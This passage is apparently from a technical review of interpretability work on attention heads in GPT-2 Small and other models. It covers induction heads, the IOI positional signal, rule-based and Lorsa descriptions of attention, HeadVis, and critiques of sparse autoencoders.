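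*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest recent parallel to the split between 5.1 and 5.5. The researchers arranged eight random tokens in four orders and repeated each order eight times in a shuffled sequence, so the same token could have several successors, depending on the order in use. In three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, some induction heads, which the researchers call adaptive, learned to attend to the successor from the right order. Other induction heads, which they call static, did not. The adaptive heads were in later layers than the static ones. In GPT-2 Small, 5.1 and 5.5 are in the same layer, so depth cannot explain their difference.

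Adaptive heads can do more than match a longer run of tokens. One test sentence mentions the Alamo in San Antonio and the bridge in San Francisco, then ends with the speaker realising, after seeing the Alamo, how much they liked "San". The word before this last "San" differs from the words before the earlier two, so matching a longer prefix does not help. An adaptive head still attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended to both about equally. The pattern held across 32 prompts of this kind.

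Saanum and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they removed a head that attends one token back. An adaptive induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one, but it almost entirely lost its preference for those from the right order. This suggests that an induction head's sensitivity to context depends on the output of earlier heads. The experiments on heads 5.1 and 5.5 did not test for this dependence.

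Other evidence suggests that sensitivity to longer matches is common, at least in Mistral-7B, and varies in degree. Oskin measured it on four novels, comparing each head's attention to the token after a match with its average attention at the same distance. In 107 heads, a one-token match at least tripled attention. In 101 of these, a longer match increased it further, by a factor of at least 1.5. Five heads responded about equally to short and long matches, and one responded less to long ones. Oskin selected only heads that responded strongly to a one-token match, which would leave out any head that responds only to longer matches.

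A mathematical result shows how one mechanism could produce both kinds of behaviour. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied small transformers trained on artificial sequences in which the last *k* tokens determine the probabilities for the next one. They proved that a two-layer network can weight every earlier position by how well its context matches the current one. The first layer copies the preceding *k* tokens to each position, and a single induction head in the second layer compares them. The attention that this head gives to a position is proportional to

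$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i \in M} \beta_i\Big)$$

where *M* is the set of context tokens that match and $\beta_i$ measures how much a match at distance *i* counts. If the values are very large, only full matches receive noticeable attention. Smaller values let partial matches contribute too. The trained networks developed the attention patterns that the theory predicts.

Two invented heads show what this could mean for 5.1 and 5.5. Suppose one earlier position matches the current context and 100 others do not match at all. If a head has $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 3$, a one-token match receives e³ / (e³ + 100), or 17% of its attention, and a two-token match receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 100), or 80%. If another head has $\beta_1 = 6$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, the match receives 80% in both cases. The first head would look like a long-prefix specialist and the second like a short-prefix head, although both follow the same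 rule with different settings. The sharp jump in the score of 5.1 is therefore compatible with a smooth preference for longer matches. The work on artificial sequences does not show whether the heads of GPT-2 Small follow this rule.

Induction heads can also specialize by what they copy. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that some heads copy the next token while others copy the meaning of a whole word, with little overlap between the two groups. When they disabled the strongest token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate words, and it paraphrased sentences that it should have copied exactly. Disabling the meaning-copying heads harmed translation but not exact copying. The division is incomplete, since head 11.2 of that model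 ranked third for copying tokens and also attended strongly to the ends of whole words, as the meaning-copying heads do.

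## How have the catalogue and its SAEs been used, and what has later work shown?

After the catalogue, the same team applied its SAEs to the IOI task, which Wang and colleagues had already explained head by head. In "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to", induction and duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", where they mark the name as a repeat and write a "positional signal" that points back to the first "John". S-inhibition heads pass both to the name movers. Wang and colleagues showed that the positional signal matters, but left open what it encodes.

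### What the positional signal records

Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal with the layer 5 SAE. They wrote the layer's output as a sum of features plus the SAE's error, zeroed one feature at a time, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell. Hundreds of features were active at the second "John" in at least one of 100 prompts, but only three had a notable effect. All three are active on repeated tokens, two when the earlier copy comes before "and" and one when it comes after. This suggested that the signal records which side of "and" the repeated name first appeared on.

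The researchers then tested the idea without an SAE. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a different prompt. That prompt had other names, filler text at the start and more filler between the two copies of the repeated name, but the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the correct name, on a scale where 0% is the result of zeroing the outputs. When the other prompt differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept about 43%.

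So the signal depends heavily on the word "and", but not much on absolute position, distance or the particular name. The researchers hypothesized that only a name's side of "and" matters, but the 43% result makes this uncertain. Both experiments kept the order of the two names, so order may be a second cue. "Alongside" also joins two names and might weakly activate the same features. Xuyang Ge and colleagues separately found features related to "and" in this task.

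All three features come mainly from head 5.5, which the catalogue labels an induction head. The label correctly describes where the head attends but doesn't indicate that its output distinguishes the two sides of "and".

The team also followed the signal into later layers, using a second set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the residual stream. They multiplied the weights along the path from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in how strongly 9.9 attends to the name after "and". When the repeated name came before "and", the signal increased this attention, so the "inhibition" head was partly promoting the correct name.

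They could not trace the whole circuit this way. The SAEs for layers 0, 7 and 8 weakened the model's preference for the correct name. Those for layers 9 to 11 strengthened it, but changed the model's predictions so much that the researchers regarded this as damage too. They suspect that the late layers need a separate feature for each name, and that most names are too rare for the SAE to learn.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) provide some support for this explanation in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They built reference features for the same circuit from labelled prompts. For example, the feature for "Mary" as the answer is the average activation on prompts where "Mary" is correct, minus the overall average. Using some newer types of SAE, trained only on IOI prompts, they could edit the names and positions in the model's activations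 about as well as with the reference features. Names are common in such prompts, so the result does not show that an SAE trained on ordinary web text would do as well.

### What the team released, and who used it

The team published the weights of all the SAEs and dashboards for each head's features. Johnny Lin added the features to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. The team also contributed code to the software library SAELens so that other researchers can insert an SAE into a running model and switch off individual features.

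Krzyzanowski built a tool that applies DFA repeatedly. It starts from one feature, finds the earlier token that contributed most and the features active there, and continues back through earlier attention layers. The tool treats attention patterns as fixed and cannot trace a path through an MLP. He tried it on a catalogue feature that is active on female pronouns. In a sentence that introduces Amanda Heyman and continues with "She", the main contribution came from the token "anda" in "Amanda", where features for female first names were active.

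The head labels have been harder to reuse. In February 2025, Chris McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, compared the vectors GPT-2 Small's heads produce with the model's vocabulary. McCormick found the team's spreadsheet of notes on the 144 heads but could not make sense of most of its shorthand. McCormick did try the label "long context" for head 11.3. On the sentence "The baseball player hit a home run", the head produced similar baseball-related vectors at every token, which fits the label. But no token attended to those vectors, and this was only one sentence.

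### Rules in place of examples

Krzyzanowski interpreted features by reading passages that activated them. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) considered this subjective and tried to replace it with explicit rules. They followed Kissane and colleagues' training setup but trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features for each of the 144 heads. Each feature therefore belongs to one head, which removes the need for the weight score but splits any feature that several heads produce together.

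Each rule connects a feature *k* at an earlier token with a feature *q* at the current token. Friedman and colleagues took both from Bloom's residual-stream SAEs and calculated two scores from the head's weights:

$$\text{attention score}(q,k) = \mathbf{d}_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K \mathbf{d}_k \qquad \text{value score}(k) = \mathbf{d}_k^{\top} W_V^{\top} \mathbf{u}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_q$ and $\mathbf{d}_k$ are the directions of the two features, and $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction that the head's SAE uses to compute the output feature. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the head's queries, keys and values. The better the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more attention the earlier token receives. If both scores are positive, the output feature should be active whenever *k* appears somewhere before *q*. The researchers call this a skip-gram rule. For example,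 one feature of head 0.0 is active on "then" when "If" appears earlier.

An absence rule describes what switches a feature off. For example, another feature of head 0.0 is active on "com" at the end of a web address, unless the address contains "twitter". Normally "com" attends to "://", which has an attention score of 0.079 and a value score of 0.119. The word "twitter" has a higher attention score, 0.097, but a value score of only −0.007, so it suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". The researchers also found a few counting rules, such as one for a feature of head 0.10 that tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

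Researchers tested the skip-gram rules on a sample of 100 features per head, checking whether the rules could distinguish the passages that activated a feature most from random passages where it was inactive. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules and still had lower scores.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test is lenient. A random passage rarely resembles the ones that activate a feature, so a rule that is much too broad can still score well. The rules are easiest to read in the first layer, where the input features correspond to single tokens. In later layers, a rule connects features that themselves need interpreting.

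Absence rules are common. The paper gives the share of first-layer features with a suppressing token as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another, and the share rises in later layers. Some of the catalogue's labels may therefore be too broad, and reading more passages that activate a feature would not reveal this, because those passages cannot show what would have switched it off.

### Replacing the heads

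Other researchers have tried to replace the attention layer with units that each have a single function. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute layer called Lorsa. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size to GPT-2 Small, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads of each layer with about 6,000 small heads, of which 64 are active on each token. Each small head writes in a single direction, as an SAE feature does, but also has its own attention pattern. This matters for features that several original heads build together, because no single original head's attention pattern explains them.

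The small heads in the substitute layer took on narrower versions of known roles, including an induction head that predicts only "you". To compare these heads with SAE units, the researchers had GPT-4o describe units of both kinds and then use the descriptions to predict what the units would do. The small heads scored significantly better in six of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

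He and colleagues also measured how many of the original heads each small head draws on. In the main text, about 25% draw on more than one, but the more detailed breakdown in the appendix gives about half, with about a quarter drawing on two original heads and another quarter on three or more. If GPT-2 Small is similar, many units would be missing from the catalogue, because its ranking favours features that rely mostly on one head.

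The method has two problems: most of its small heads are inactive, and the heads are not fully independent because groups of 64 share the weights that determine where they attend. The paper also wrongly states that attempts to interpret more than 90% of the heads in the catalogue failed. Krzyzanowski described every head, and the 90% figure is the share that appeared to have several roles.

Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried a similar replacement layer and found some interpretable heads, but could not get it to train well. They had more success with multi-token transcoders, the networks they used to find evidence for superposition. A transcoder feature reads information at an earlier token, moves it along a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes it at a later token. The mixture is fixed, whereas how much each head contributes to an SAE feature varies from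 text to text. When the researchers grouped features with similar mixtures, some groups had a clear theme, such as induction, punctuation that separates items, or computer code. This supports the catalogue's assumption that features from the same heads tend to be related.

Jermyn and colleagues also trained an SAE on the value vectors of two layers together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs for the same accuracy, which suggests that some features span both layers. The catalogue uses a separate SAE for each layer, so it would split such features. Jermyn and colleagues describe all of this as preliminary. They found SAEs on attention outputs convenient to train, but only moderately useful for tracing how a model reaches an answer, because the features were often easy to guess from the rest of the trace.

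### What queries and keys add

None of these methods fully explains why a head attends where it does. HeadVis, a tool Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, addresses this question more directly. It shows a head's attention on many texts and what the head copies. It also splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to.

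The researchers tried the tool on heads from Claude Haiku 3.5, including the one with three uses: years, split words and newlines. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed three clusters, one for each use, which is good evidence that the uses are distinct. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the examples nor the feature pairs had revealed.

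Another head seemed to have several roles but may have only one. Earlier work had found that it picks out the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, its strongest examples included no such questions, and the features involved in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment-classification prompt and a dialogue did not overlap. However, the head's key weights map features that are almost unrelated in the residual stream to similar keys. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single role, which is to find and copy any content that the model has marked as relevant, but they checked only a handful of examples and do not yet have a precise description to test.

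Krzyzanowski's method could easily have mistaken a head like this for a polysemantic one, because it copies different content in different texts and its top ten output features might look unrelated. Reading more output features might not help, because the similarity between its uses is in the queries and keys. Some of the heads in GPT-2 Small that he counted as polysemantic may therefore have a single role, which would lower the 90% figure.

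HeadVis also showed that the token a head attends to may not reveal what information the head reads there. One head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. The later head tends to link a country with something from a different one, and replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The DFA scores behind the catalogue have the same weakness, since they identify the contributing token but not the information stored there.

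### Do SAEs find the right features?

All the labels in the catalogue depend on the features that the SAEs happened to learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs do not find the unique and complete set of basic features that some researchers had hoped to find with a large enough SAE. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction by adding information it had missed, while others duplicated what it already had.

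Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the feature directions of other SAEs and found that many features were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for "Einstein", for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The training objective encourages such combinations because it rewards keeping fewer features active. A small SAE might represent a blue square with separate features for "blue" and "square", while a larger one can use a single "blue square" feature.

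In the catalogue, a head's top ten features therefore depend partly on the size of the SAE. If the layer 6 SAE had a single general induction feature, that feature would take one of head 6.9's ten places, and the other nine might reveal different roles. If the SAE has a separate induction feature for each predicted token, these features can fill all ten places and make the head appear to have only one role. A larger SAE could also make a head look more mixed, by splitting one role into parts that a reader does not recognise as related. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Repeating the catalogue with SAEs of different sizes would show which labels are stable.

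*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading types of SAE on artificial data with known features. Three of them found only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction scores, including those of the catalogue's SAEs, are therefore weak evidence that the features are the ones the model uses. The best evidence for particular features comes from tests that didn't use SAEs, such as those on heads 10.2, 5.1 and 5.5 and on the word "and".

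SAEs have also done poorly on some practical tasks. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that classifiers built on SAE features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. The tests included prompts unlike those in the training data. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. Its members included Conmy and Nanda, who had supervised the catalogue. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods matched SAEs on several related tasks, though they did not rule out other uses.

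The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such tests are weak evidence of whether SAEs describe a model well. He argued that even a perfect set of features might not produce classifiers that work better on new kinds of data. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision was based on several failed applications and known defects, such as missing features. He added that a large gap between SAEs and probes suggests the SAEs had not captured the right concepts. Another compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can suggest hypotheses without revealing the directions a model uses.

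The catalogue mainly uses SAEs to suggest hypotheses, so the weak results of SAEs in classification are not strong evidence against it. Features missing from the SAEs are a more serious problem, and may be why the label for head 7.9 leaves out S-inhibition.
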